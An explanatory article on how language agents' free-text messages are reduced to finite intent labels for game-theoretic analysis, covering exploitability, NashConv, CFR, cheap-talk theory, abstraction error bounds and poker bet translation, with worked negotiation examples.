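# Reducing free-text messages to strategic intents for game-theoretic analysis of language agents

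## Games, messages and what exploitability measures

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other decision-makers do. It usually describes a game by listing the players, the moves open to each of them, and what each receives at the end. Negotiation and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the hidden werewolves among them by talking, are harder to describe this way than chess or poker, because players act mostly by talking and can say anything. This difficulty became practical with language agents, which are programs built on large language models that act by writing text. Researchers who want to calculate good play for such an agent, or how badly an opponent could beat it, usually replace the open set of messages with a short list of labels such as "propose a price" or "claim to be the Seer". Here, an utterance is one free-text message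 that a player sends in a game, and an intent is a label from a finite set that stands for what a message does strategically. Each system defines its own set of intents.

Free-text messages need labels because there are too many possible messages to analyse exactly. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of size V allows V^L messages of length L, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARIA*, which presents a method for training language agents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) present a dataset of people haggling over second-hand goods, who wrote 15.5 tokens per turn on average. A 15-token message from the gpt-oss vocabulary can take about 3.5 × 10^79 forms,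 and one such message from each side gives roughly 10^159 possible exchanges. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, and in *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) regard an exact worst-case calculation at that size as intractable.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but if only ten continuations made sense at each token, there would still be 10^15 sensible messages for a single turn. Formal models of language games still include the full set of strings. For example, *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena in which language models play social games against each other, defines the actions as all token sequences a model can generate, with a smaller admissible subset that the game software can parse.

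### The vocabulary, in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a move at the same time. A payoff is what a player receives at the end: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. "Always rock" is a strategy, and so is "rock 40% of the time, paper 30%, scissors 30%". *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses the second strategy as its practice opponent.

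A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. Against the 40/30/30 player, rock earns an average of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 per round, scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the best response is to throw paper every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In this game, both players must choose each move with equal probability, which leaves no reply that earns more than 0.

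Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, compared with a stated baseline. In a two-player zero-sum game, the usual baseline is the value of the game, meaning the payoff each side gets when both play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that value is 0. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, playing one move 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has 0.1, and playing all three equally often has 0.

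NashConv applies the same idea to all the players at once. It is the sum, over players, of what each could gain by changing strategy alone:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[ u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right]$$

Here π is the full set of strategies, u_i is player i's expected payoff, and b_i is that player's best response to the other players' strategies π_{-i}. If both players use the 40/30/30 mix, each earns 0 and could earn 0.1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.2. NashConv is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. In *OpenSpiel*, a widely used software library for research on games, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which is again 0.1 here. Some authors don't divide, so two published figures for a two-player game may differ by a factor of two only because of this convention.

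An information set is a group of situations that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate it by having the first player write a move on paper and lay it face down before the second player chooses. Three histories are possible, but the second player sees the same thing in all three, so they form one information set and the second player must use the same strategy in each. If the paper is face up, the set splits into three, and the second player can answer each move separately and win 1 every round. In a conversation, the reader sees each message, so every distinct message creates a new information set for whoever has to reply.

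### Where a low figure is a guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with exploitability ε earns on average at least the value of the game minus ε against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) calls this the "unbeatability" of equilibrium play. The guarantee applies only to opponent strategies included in the game as modelled.

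Exploitability also measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly the better player. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an opponent has to search for the winning line.

When players share interests, an equilibrium strategy may no longer guarantee at least the equilibrium payoff. Ganzfried and colleagues use the textbook game in which a wife and husband choose between opera and football. If both go to the opera, the wife gets 3 and the husband 2. If both go to football, she gets 2 and he gets 3. If they go to different events, each gets 0. Going together to either event is a Nash equilibrium. If the wife chooses opera and the husband football, each plays a strategy from one of these equilibria, but both get the worst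 possible payoff. NashConv for this pair of strategies is 4, since either player could gain 2 by switching alone. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because combining strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium.

Adding players causes the same problem even when payoffs still sum to zero. Any two-player game can become a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no moves and absorbs the difference, a construction that also appears in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). NashConv also considers only one deviating player at a time, so it doesn't account for two opponents who coordinate, as players commonly do in Werewolf or in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Equilibrium strategies may still do well in practice. In three-player Kuhn poker, a toy version with four cards, the equilibrium agent of Ganzfried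 and colleagues finished ahead of ten agents from a class project, though this is evidence only about those ten opponents.

Low exploitability is also weak evidence of how an agent treats others in mixed-motive games, where an agent can play close to equilibrium and still systematically take advantage of its partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play in language models. Pushing the mechanism toward equilibrium made an agent more exploitative in settings such as negotiation and auctions, where the cooperative side gave up value.

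### How CFR finds an equilibrium

Many equilibrium calculations in this field use counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. Regret is the difference between the payoff a move would have earned and the payoff the chosen move did earn, with the other players' moves held fixed. Neller and Lanctot give the example of a player who throws rock against paper and loses. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player chooses the next move in proportion to these regrets, with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then throws scissors against rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the next probabilities to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The probabilities keep changing from round to round, but when both players follow this rule in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach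 an equilibrium.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR, which tracks regret separately at every information set and weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players would have led there. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret falls below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. In other games the general result is weaker, and average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play that no player would gain by abandoning in advance for one fixed strategy.

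This takes memory proportional to the number of information sets times the number of actions at each, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes. Both numbers become enormous when utterances are actions.

### One buyer, one seller, three messages

One of the advertisements that He and colleagues collected offers a ten-year-old television for $275. Suppose the buyer will pay at most $230 and the seller will take no less than $180. Under the payoff rule in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a deal at price p gives the buyer 230 − p and the seller p − 180, and both get 0 without a deal. The buyer writes first. The seller then either holds at $220, which gives the buyer 10 and the seller 40, or drops to $200, which gives the buyer 30 and the seller 20.

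The buyer might write "The price is too high for a ten-year-old set," "Come down a little and I will pick it up tonight," or "My mother is very sick and this would cheer her up, please go lower." None of these messages names a figure, and each contains a phrase that triggers the "vague-price" rule in He and colleagues' system. We can call this intent "ask for a lower price".

An encoder is the rule or model that assigns an intent to an utterance. He and colleagues wrote their encoder by hand as a short list of keyword patterns, while Yang and colleagues group messages automatically by similarity of meaning. A decoder is the model that writes an utterance for a chosen intent. The decoder of He and colleagues retrieves a stored human message that has the same intent and a similar context, then fills in the price if there is one.

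In the full game, which is the one actually played, players can write anything and the seller reads the exact sentence. In the abstract game, players choose intents instead, so the seller learns only that the buyer has asked for a lower price. The three messages put the seller in three information sets in the full game but only one in the abstract game. In the full game, the seller can drop to $200 when the buyer mentions a sick mother and hold at $220 otherwise, but the abstract game cannot represent this strategy.

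If a sale is certain, the two payoffs add up to $50 at any price, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games still applies, with the constant added. The guarantee no longer applies when either side can walk away, because both may then lose.

Real conversations are harder to encode than these three sentences. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. They avoid the problem by having their agents submit offers through a separate structured command and use free text alongside it for persuasion. This makes payoffs exact while leaving persuasion open-ended. According to He and colleagues, their labels are not meant to capture the full meaning of a message, and the recorded haggling over the television shows this. The seller offered $245 with free delivery if the buyer lived nearby, and the buyer countered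 with $225 delivered. The labels for the two turns kept the prices, 245 and 225, but omitted the delivery terms.

### Three uses of intents

Intents can also be used to choose what an agent says. In the system of He and colleagues, one component picks the next intent and the decoder puts it into words. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, similarly bases its messages on planned moves. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024), an equilibrium solver picks an instruction, such as a tone or a style of argument, for a language model to follow. If the set of intents is poor, such an agent misses good options. The decoder can also fail to express the chosen intent. In debates, a separate model recognized the requested style in 75 of 100 messages.

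**Interpreting what others say.** The encoder turns incoming messages into labels, and the agent uses the labels to plan. An agent that receives only the labels gives the same reply to all three requests about the television, so it can't use clues in the wording or be swayed by an appeal to sympathy. Most language agents receive more than the labels. In the system of He and colleagues, the strategy component receives only labels, but the decoder receives the whole conversation, so wording can still affect what the agent writes.

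The list of instructions also limits the opponent when exploitability is measured. Gemp and colleagues compute NashConv for their dialogue games by adding up what each player would gain by switching to another instruction on the list. If a player would gain more from a sentence that no listed instruction produces, the sum leaves out that extra gain. Unlike the other two uses, which affect how the agent plays, this one affects the number that readers take as evidence of the agent's safety.

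Limiting the attacker can only lower the measured exploitability, and it is hard to guess by how much. Timbers and colleagues tested two approximate attackers on deliberately bad strategies in a cut-down no-limit hold'em, where the true exploitability is known. Against a player who acts at random, an attacker built on poker rules of thumb won 5.69 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game, and a learned attacker won 8.71. Against a player who always calls, the rule-of-thumb attacker did better, winning 2.31 of a possible 2.33, while the learned one won only 1.61.

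When Zinkevich and colleagues introduced CFR, they warned that a strategy with low exploitability inside an abstract game may still lose to a strategy from outside it. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, where they write that an agent that has mastered a limited set of actions may still be easy to exploit with an utterance from outside that set.

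## What theory says is lost when many messages share one intent

In a large class of economic models, the wording of messages has no effect on how a game turns out, and a short list of intents loses nothing. This standard result seems to conflict with the possibility that an unlisted utterance could beat an agent.

### The case for grouping

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the basic model, in which a sender learns a fact and sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message takes an action. Both players' payoffs depend only on the fact and the action, so a message matters only through what the receiver infers from it. Suppose the sender writes "blue" for good news and "green" for bad news. If both players swap the meanings of the two words, every action and payoff stays the same, so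 renaming the messages in an equilibrium always gives another equilibrium.

Most of the messages are unnecessary too. In an equilibrium with any number of messages, each message leads the receiver to some action or random mix of actions, and the sender could name that response directly instead. If several messages lead to the same response, that response is best after each of them, so it is still best when the receiver can't tell them apart. The sender has no reason to change either, because the same responses are available. One message per distinct response is therefore enough, and in many models one per action is enough. By this reasoning, a television seller who can only hold the price or drop it needs to distinguish about two kinds of message from the buyer.

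The list can be short even when the fact varies continuously. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the fact. Wolitzky works through a version in which the fact is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to that number, and the sender wants an action higher by a fixed amount b. A sender whose number is on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05, three intervals fit, with boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. Four don't fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the others would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which total 1.2, more than the available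 1. Even a sender who can write anything in English can therefore convey only which of three intervals contains the number.

A stronger conflict of interest shortens the list. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as one in which the receiver ignores all messages. A small amount of talk can still be valuable when interests partly agree. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller cares only about making a sale. Reporting which good is better takes only two messages and raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

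Grouping messages also has a practical justification for language models. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study how to work out what an agent would have done under different circumstances. They point out that the agent's action is often only implicit in the text it writes, and that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. Comparing tokens can therefore give biased or meaningless answers, so they compare high-level features of the action instead.

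### What a shared language changes

"Blue" and "green" in the example above get their meaning only from the players' strategies. But people and language models start with a shared language, so they can understand a sentence they didn't expect. Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) therefore assumes that the receiver knows what an unexpected message, or neologism, literally means and only has to decide whether to believe it. Roughly, the message "I am one of these types of sender" is credible if those types, and no others, would gain if the receiver believed it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no sender could gain by sending a credible neologism instead. This test rules out some implausible equilibria, but in some games it rules out every equilibrium.

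An equilibrium computed over a fixed list of intents can break down once a player may send a new sentence, or neologism, that the other player understands and has reason to believe. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants reached a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, meaning that no credible neologism could upset it. Senders also deviated from equilibrium as the neologism's credibility predicted, and receivers' behaviour showed that they understood why.

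Other models give literal meaning a larger role. Streb's *Meaningful Talk* requires messages to convey information through their literal meaning, which rules out equilibria in which the players give words private meanings. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range and information that nobody can falsify as the other. In between, lying is possible but lowers the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on the distance between the message and the truth, so two messages that lead to the same action can have different payoffs.

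All of these models still allow messages to be grouped by content. "The price is too high" and "That is more than it is worth" make much the same claim, so a list of intents could treat them as one without losing anything that matters in these models. The list might need more entries than the cheap-talk model suggests, but not one for every paraphrase.

### When paraphrases have different effects

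Grouping messages by content fails when players care about how something is described. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines payoffs on "situations" instead of outcomes. A situation is a complete and consistent set of statements about the game in some chosen language. A player can prefer one situation to another only if that language can express the difference, so changing the language changes the game.

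One of their examples is a shopper who thinks of prices in $10 brackets. This shopper treats $300 and $301 as the same price but sees a real difference between $299 and $300. A retailer who knows the brackets will charge a price near the top of one. Brackets may be wider for expensive goods. If they are $500 wide around $20,000, the shopper cannot prefer $20,000 to $20,050.

The brackets work like an encoder that turns the retailer's exact price into a label. The shopper reacts only to the label, and the retailer keeps the difference. The shopper loses nothing as measured by its own utility, but it can lose almost the full width of the bracket in money on each purchase. Making an agent read only labels therefore doesn't protect it if the real payoffs vary within a label.

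A game with payoffs of this kind can also have no equilibrium for a solver to find. Bjorndahl and colleagues give an example by modifying the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the modified version, a player who defects gets −1 if the other was certain they would. If both players are sure to defect and both know it, each would rather cooperate, but if there is any doubt, defecting is still better. The modified game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, which means that no pair of strategies has a NashConv of exactly zero.

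Experiments with people show that descriptions do affect choices. Most economic models, including those that allow for altruism or a dislike of inequality, calculate a player's utility from the money each player receives. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review experiments that such models cannot explain:

- People cooperated at different rates in the prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter called it "the community game" and when the name was "the Wall Street game".
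- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Responders refused more often when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff".
- Some participants had to choose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More of them chose the larger total when the instructions called it "more generous".

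Some of these effects are unreliable. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another. Some experiments found that players were more generous when the instructions described the choice as taking from the other player, but others did not. Capraro and colleagues find general agreement only that wording matters when it activates moral concerns. Their review covers mainly anonymous games that people play once, which are much simpler than a negotiation.

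Players can also use such effects deliberately. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence (2024)* describes an experiment in which recipients in a dictator game chose the instructions the dictators would read. A significant proportion picked wording that was likely to bring them more money. Every version offered the dictator the same options, so the recipients were in effect choosing among utterances that shared one intent.

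Grouping messages by intent can hide ways to exploit an agent through wording. In equilibrium, a rational listener would learn to ignore wording that anyone can use without penalty, but exploitability concerns one fixed agent, which may react to wording in ways that no equilibrium would support. The difference is clearest in zero-sum games, where talk has no value when both sides play well, and an agent that ignored every message would lose nothing. But an agent that has learned from human conversations to respond to a sad story gives its opponent an advantage that the equilibrium analysis leaves out.

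### Why the abstract figure is a lower bound

The relation between the two games follows from a short proof. Fix the agent's strategy σ, including how it reacts to wording. Fix a decoder D, which writes message m for intent z after conversation h with probability D(m | z, h). An opponent in the abstract game chooses intents with probabilities τ(z | h). The agent then receives message m with probability

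$$\pi_\tau(m \mid h) = \sum_z \tau(z \mid h)\, D(m \mid z, h)$$

This formula gives the probability of each message in each situation, so it describes a strategy in the full game. An opponent in the full game could play it by choosing an intent and running the decoder. Every intent-level strategy therefore has a counterpart among the full-game strategies. The best result over a larger set of strategies cannot be worse, so

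$$B_{\text{abs}} = \max_\tau u(\pi_\tau, \sigma) \;\le\; \max_\pi u(\pi, \sigma) = B_{\text{full}}$$

where u is the opponent's expected payoff. Subtracting the same baseline from both sides shows that abstract exploitability is never higher than exploitability in the full game. The difference, B_full − B_abs, is the within-label gap. If the encoder gives every possible utterance some label, even a catch-all such as "other", then any better message that the opponent might find lies inside one of the labels.

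The proof also holds for games that aren't zero-sum or have more than two players, as long as everyone except the deviating player stays fixed. It applies to each term of NashConv, where the baseline is the player's current payoff. Apart from sampling error, the NashConv that Gemp and colleagues compute over their list of instructions is therefore a lower bound on the NashConv with free text and the same judge of payoffs.

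The inequality requires the same agent on both sides. If researchers replace an agent that reads full messages with a simpler one that reads only labels, they are measuring the simpler agent. The decoder must also stay fixed, because changing it changes B_abs. It may use only information that the opponent would have. If the decoder had access to the seller's lowest acceptable price, its wording could reveal that price, and an abstract opponent might then do better than any legitimate opponent in the full game.

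Both best responses must also be exact. Researchers who search for free-text attacks will usually find ones whose payoff is below the true maximum. If the search is weak, their payoff may be lower than that of the exact best response over intents, and the measured gap may be negative even though the true gap cannot be.

The baseline is the easiest condition to overlook. In two-player zero-sum games it is normally the value of the game, which is out of reach for free text, so it is tempting to use the value of the abstract game instead. A small zero-sum example shows what can go wrong. The table gives the opponent's payoffs:

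| Opponent's choice | Agent plays X | Agent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Message on the list | 4 | 2 |
| Message not on the list | 6 | 5 |

In the full game, the agent does best with Y, which holds the opponent to the game's value of 5. An agent that plays X lets the opponent earn 6, so its exploitability is 1. If the abstract game leaves out the unlisted message, the value to the opponent falls to 2 and the opponent earns 4 against X, so exploitability measured from the new value is 2. The opponent's best payoff against X has fallen, as the inequality requires, but the value has fallen further, so the abstract game overstates the agent's exploitability. If the abstract game restricts the agent's own choices instead, the recomputed value can rise and make the agent look less exploitable than it is.

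### A buyer who pleads

In a new example, a buyer can accept the seller's current offer and earn 3, or ask for a lower price and earn 6 if the seller concedes and 2 if not. The seller concedes to a plain request with probability 0.2 and to a pleading one with probability 0.9. Both kinds of message have the intent "ask for a lower price", and the decoder writes a pleading version 5% of the time.

A buyer in the abstract game can choose whether to ask for a concession but not how to word the request. The chance of a concession is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235, and asking earns 2 + 4 × 0.235 = 2.94 on average. Accepting earns 3, so the best response is to accept. Relative to accepting, the buyer's gain in the abstract game is 0, so the seller looks impossible to exploit.

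In the full game, the buyer can plead every time. This earns 2 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6, a gain of 2.6. Since the abstract gain is 0, the entire 2.6 is within-label gap. The loss comes from averaging. For a single decision like this one, the gap is

$$\max_m q(m) \;-\; \max_z \sum_m D(m \mid z)\, q(m)$$

where q(m) is what message m earns. The abstract opponent gets the average over the decoder's wordings for an intent, and the full-game opponent gets the best wording. When all the messages under each label earn the same amount, as the cheap-talk argument assumes, the two are equal, provided that the decoder can express every useful label.

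How often the decoder pleads can determine whether the abstract figure shows any weakness. If it pleaded more than one time in fourteen, asking would earn more than accepting. At 8%, asking earns 3.024, so the measured gain is 0.024, while the true gain is still 2.6. Someone who changed decoders between two evaluations might conclude that the seller had become a little less safe, although the seller had not changed.

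Sampling can sometimes find such a wording. If a researcher draws 20 requests from the decoder, there is a 36% chance that none of them contains a plea, and it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one. Each wording then needs several trials, because a single concession could be luck. The researcher would also have to compare the wordings with each other, because averaging over all requests would hide the difference again.

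The gap is zero, even when the opponent has complete freedom of wording, if the agent's replies and everyone's payoffs depend only on the labels and the encoder always recovers the intent the decoder was trying to express. A seller who passes every message through an encoder before deciding comes close to meeting these conditions. But perfect recovery is a strong requirement, as the debate messages of Gemp and colleagues showed.

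### Three separate ways to lose information

The pleading buyer gains because messages with different effects share a label. Splitting the label into "ask plainly" and "plead" makes pleading the best abstract response, which earns 5.6. The abstract gain then matches the true gain among the messages considered so far.

Splitting labels according to what the decoder writes doesn't help when a useful intent is missing. Suppose the seller always concedes when the buyer mentions a cheaper set advertised nearby, but the decoder never writes this for any intent on the list. The buyer could earn 6 by mentioning it, which leaves a gap of 0.4 after the split. Sampling from the decoder would never reveal this gap, because the message has probability zero. An encoder might label such a message "other", but that label helps only if the decoder can turn it into a useful message. Someone has to think of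 the tactic or search outside the decoder's usual output.

A different kind of loss can occur when the agent's own messages reveal more than their intent. Suppose a seller refuses to lower the price. Half of such sellers are at their limit and write "I can't go lower." The other half still have room and write "I would rather not go lower." Both messages are labeled "hold". Accepting earns the buyer 3. Pushing again earns 5 if the seller has room and 0 otherwise, because the seller walks away. A buyer who sees only the label does best to accept, since pushing earns 2.5 on average. A buyer who reads the text pushes only when the seller has room and otherwise accepts, which earns 4 on average. Meta's researchers had to deal with a version of this problem in Cicero, whose messages could reveal moves it was planning.

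Whether an abstract game counts this loss depends on what it lets the opponent see. In the games of Gemp and colleagues, the instruction behind a message is private, but the text is public, and they note that a player may be able to infer the tone the other was told to use. B_abs then includes whatever the opponent can learn from the agent's wording. If the abstract game shows the opponent only labels, its best-response value may be lower still:

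$$B_{\text{labels}} \le B_{\text{abs}} \le B_{\text{full}}$$

The within-label gap, which is the step from B_abs to B_full, comes from what the opponent can write. Adding intents to the opponent's list reduces this gap. It doesn't help with a seller who gives away their limit, because that problem comes from what the opponent can read, which accounts for the step from B_labels to B_abs.

### Error bounds from game abstraction

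Researchers who study poker and similar games have tried to bound such losses in advance. They solve a smaller version of a large game, carry the solution back to the original, and ask how far it can be from an equilibrium there. Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, prove a bound for smaller games made by merging information sets, even when this makes a player forget something it once knew.

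Their bound requires the merged information sets to have matching futures. Each possible ending after one set must have a partner after the other. On the way to two partnered endings, the other players must have taken the same sequence of actions as the abstract game records them, and the player who moves at the merged sets must take the same actions from there on. Three kinds of error then enter the bound:

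- The reward error is the difference in payoff between partnered endings, after any rescaling of one set's payoffs.
- The leaf probability error is the difference in the probability that chance leads from the merged sets to those endings.
- The distribution error is the difference in how likely the player is to be at each corresponding point within the two sets, as far as chance determines this.

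The reward part of Kroer and Sandholm's bound grows with the number of decisions a player makes along one path through the game. An earlier bound grew with the number of information sets in the whole game, which is usually far larger. They tested their bound on a small poker game with dice, where it ranged from roughly the regret they measured to a hundred times that. Even in a tiny game with known payoffs, actual performance may be much better than the bound guarantees.

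Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, give an exact account of the error under weaker assumptions. If no player could gain more than ε′ by deviating in the abstract game, then in the original game player i could gain

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon' + E_{\text{map}} + E_{\text{merge}}$$

Here E_map comes from differences in payoffs and probabilities between the original game and the abstract one, and E_merge comes from treating several situations as one. The result holds for any number of players and for games that are not zero-sum, as long as play in the abstract game cannot return to an earlier information set. It is exact only once the strategies are known, because both terms depend on the strategies actually played and on player i's best response in the original game. For free text, researchers use an abstract game to avoid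 computing that best response.

Similar payoffs alone do not give a useful bound in advance, as a counterexample in the same work shows. A coin flip puts Player 1 in a left or a right situation, and Player 1 then chooses between two actions, ℓ and r. Player 2 reacts so that ℓ earns Player 1 a payoff of v on the left and nothing on the right, and r does the reverse. If Player 1 can see which situation has arisen, Player 1 earns v every time. If the abstract game merges the two situations, every strategy earns v/2 on average, half the possible payoff, even though partnered endings have exactly the same payoffs and the reward error is zero. In a zero-sum variant with payoffs of about 1 and −1, the player with merged situations loses half a unit, also with no reward error.

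The merged situations could also be two messages from a buyer. Suppose both lead to the same possible prices and payoffs, but buyers who send the first usually leave if the seller refuses, while buyers who send the second usually stay. Comparing the possible deals after each message would show no difference, but the seller could have used the wording to predict whether the buyer would leave.

Language agents also fall outside these results for a more basic reason. The theorems concern strategies carried over from the abstract game, which Kroer and Sandholm call lifted strategies. A lifted strategy may divide an intent's probability among utterances in any way, so any decoder is allowed. But it must give each intent the same total probability in all the situations that the abstract game merges. The seller who concedes to plain requests 20% of the time and to pleading 90% of the time violates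 this condition, because both requests have the same label. The bound could apply to a seller who sees only the label and lets a solver decide, but not to a language model that reads the plea.

Even if the seller follows the labels, an analyst would still have to establish the error terms. Merging two of the buyer's messages combines histories in which the buyer acted differently, so the matching condition fails unless the abstract game also treats the two messages as a single action. The probabilities then depend on which buyers use which wording. If the decoder has access to the buyer's situation and produces pleading messages more often for buyers who are short of money, the wording carries information that the shared label removes. Replacing the language model can change these probabilities even if the list of intents stays the same.

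Good groupings can be computed when the error terms are known. For certain games, Kroer and Sandholm (2014) treat the choice of which information sets to merge as a clustering problem, where the distance between two sets is the amount that merging them adds to the bound. If the payoffs are on the same scale, a simple algorithm gets within a factor of two of the best grouping at a single level of the game. Methods that cluster utterances by meaning use a different distance, so merging two messages with similar meanings is not guaranteed to add little to the bound.

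*Abstraction Agent (2026)* uses a language model to propose and score strategic features from a written description of a game. It does not traverse the game tree, so it is practical for games too large to enumerate. However, the error terms are defined on the endings of that tree, so choosing features this way does not by itself bound the error.

Numbers are easier to group than sentences. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, extend their earlier results to games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as a price or a bid. Two prices a dollar apart give payoffs a dollar apart if the same deal follows, so an analyst can use the difference between prices to decide which to group. Sentences have no comparable scale, and a small change in wording can have a large effect.

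*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty remains even if wording affects only belief. In the paper's model, a sender chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, before learning the relevant fact. The framing sets the receiver's initial belief, and later signals, such as discounts, change that belief by the ordinary rules of probability. If the signals follow a fixed rule, a very slight change in the initial belief can make the sender's expected payoff jump. A small error in predicting the belief a framing induces can therefore cause a large error in predicting the payoff. Even when the sender can pick the belief directly, without searching for words that produce it, finding an approximately best one is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. The jumps disappear if the sender can choose the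 signals together with the framing, but a test that varies only the wording keeps the signals fixed.

The television seller's choice between $220 and $200 contains a jump of this kind. Holding at $220 earns the seller 40 if the buyer stays and nothing if the buyer leaves, while dropping to $200 earns a certain 20. The seller should therefore hold if the buyer is more than 50% likely to stay, and drop if the likelihood is lower. If the buyer would accept either price, a rewording that lowers the seller's estimate from 51% to 49% raises the buyer's payoff from 10 to 30.

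## Exact calculations in poker: strategies safe in a simplified game and beatable in the real one

Poker researchers have measured how much a strategy that is safe in a simplified game can lose in the full game. The rules of poker fix every payoff, so researchers can solve the simplified game and then calculate how much an opponent using the full game's cards and bets would win against that solution.

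In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and lose the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips, or raise. The limit version fixes the size of each raise, so a player never has more than three options. The no-limit version lets a player bet any number of chips, so someone with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 possible bets.

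### How programs group cards and bets

Designers group hands by scoring each one, usually by its chance of winning and how much that chance could change as more cards appear. Hands with similar scores go into one bucket, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a shortened version of hold'em in which each betting sequence leads to 1,286,792 distinguishable situations once the first shared cards are out. The coarsest grouping puts them into 200 buckets.

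Grouping bets means keeping a few sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and "all in" (every remaining chip), and dropping the rest. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) justifies this by pointing out that a player with $20,000 gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. A list of intents combines both kinds of grouping, because it merges the messages a player receives, as buckets merge cards, and limits what players can say, as a list of bet sizes limits what they can bet.

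Real opponents still make unlisted bets, so the program needs a translation rule, which does for bets what an encoder does for utterances. An early rule picked the listed bet that was closest as a ratio. If the list has half the pot and the whole pot, the cut-off is about 71% of the pot, and an opponent with a strong hand can bet 70% and get the reply meant for a 50% bet. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, replaced the cut-off with a random choice between the two neighbouring bets. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, then proposed a new formula for that choice. If the bet is x times the pot and the neighbouring listed bets are A and B times the pot, the program reads the bet as A with probability

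$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) gives an example in which the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2. The nearest listed actions are a check (A = 0) and a quarter-pot bet (B = 0.25). The formula gives 0.05/0.30, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise.

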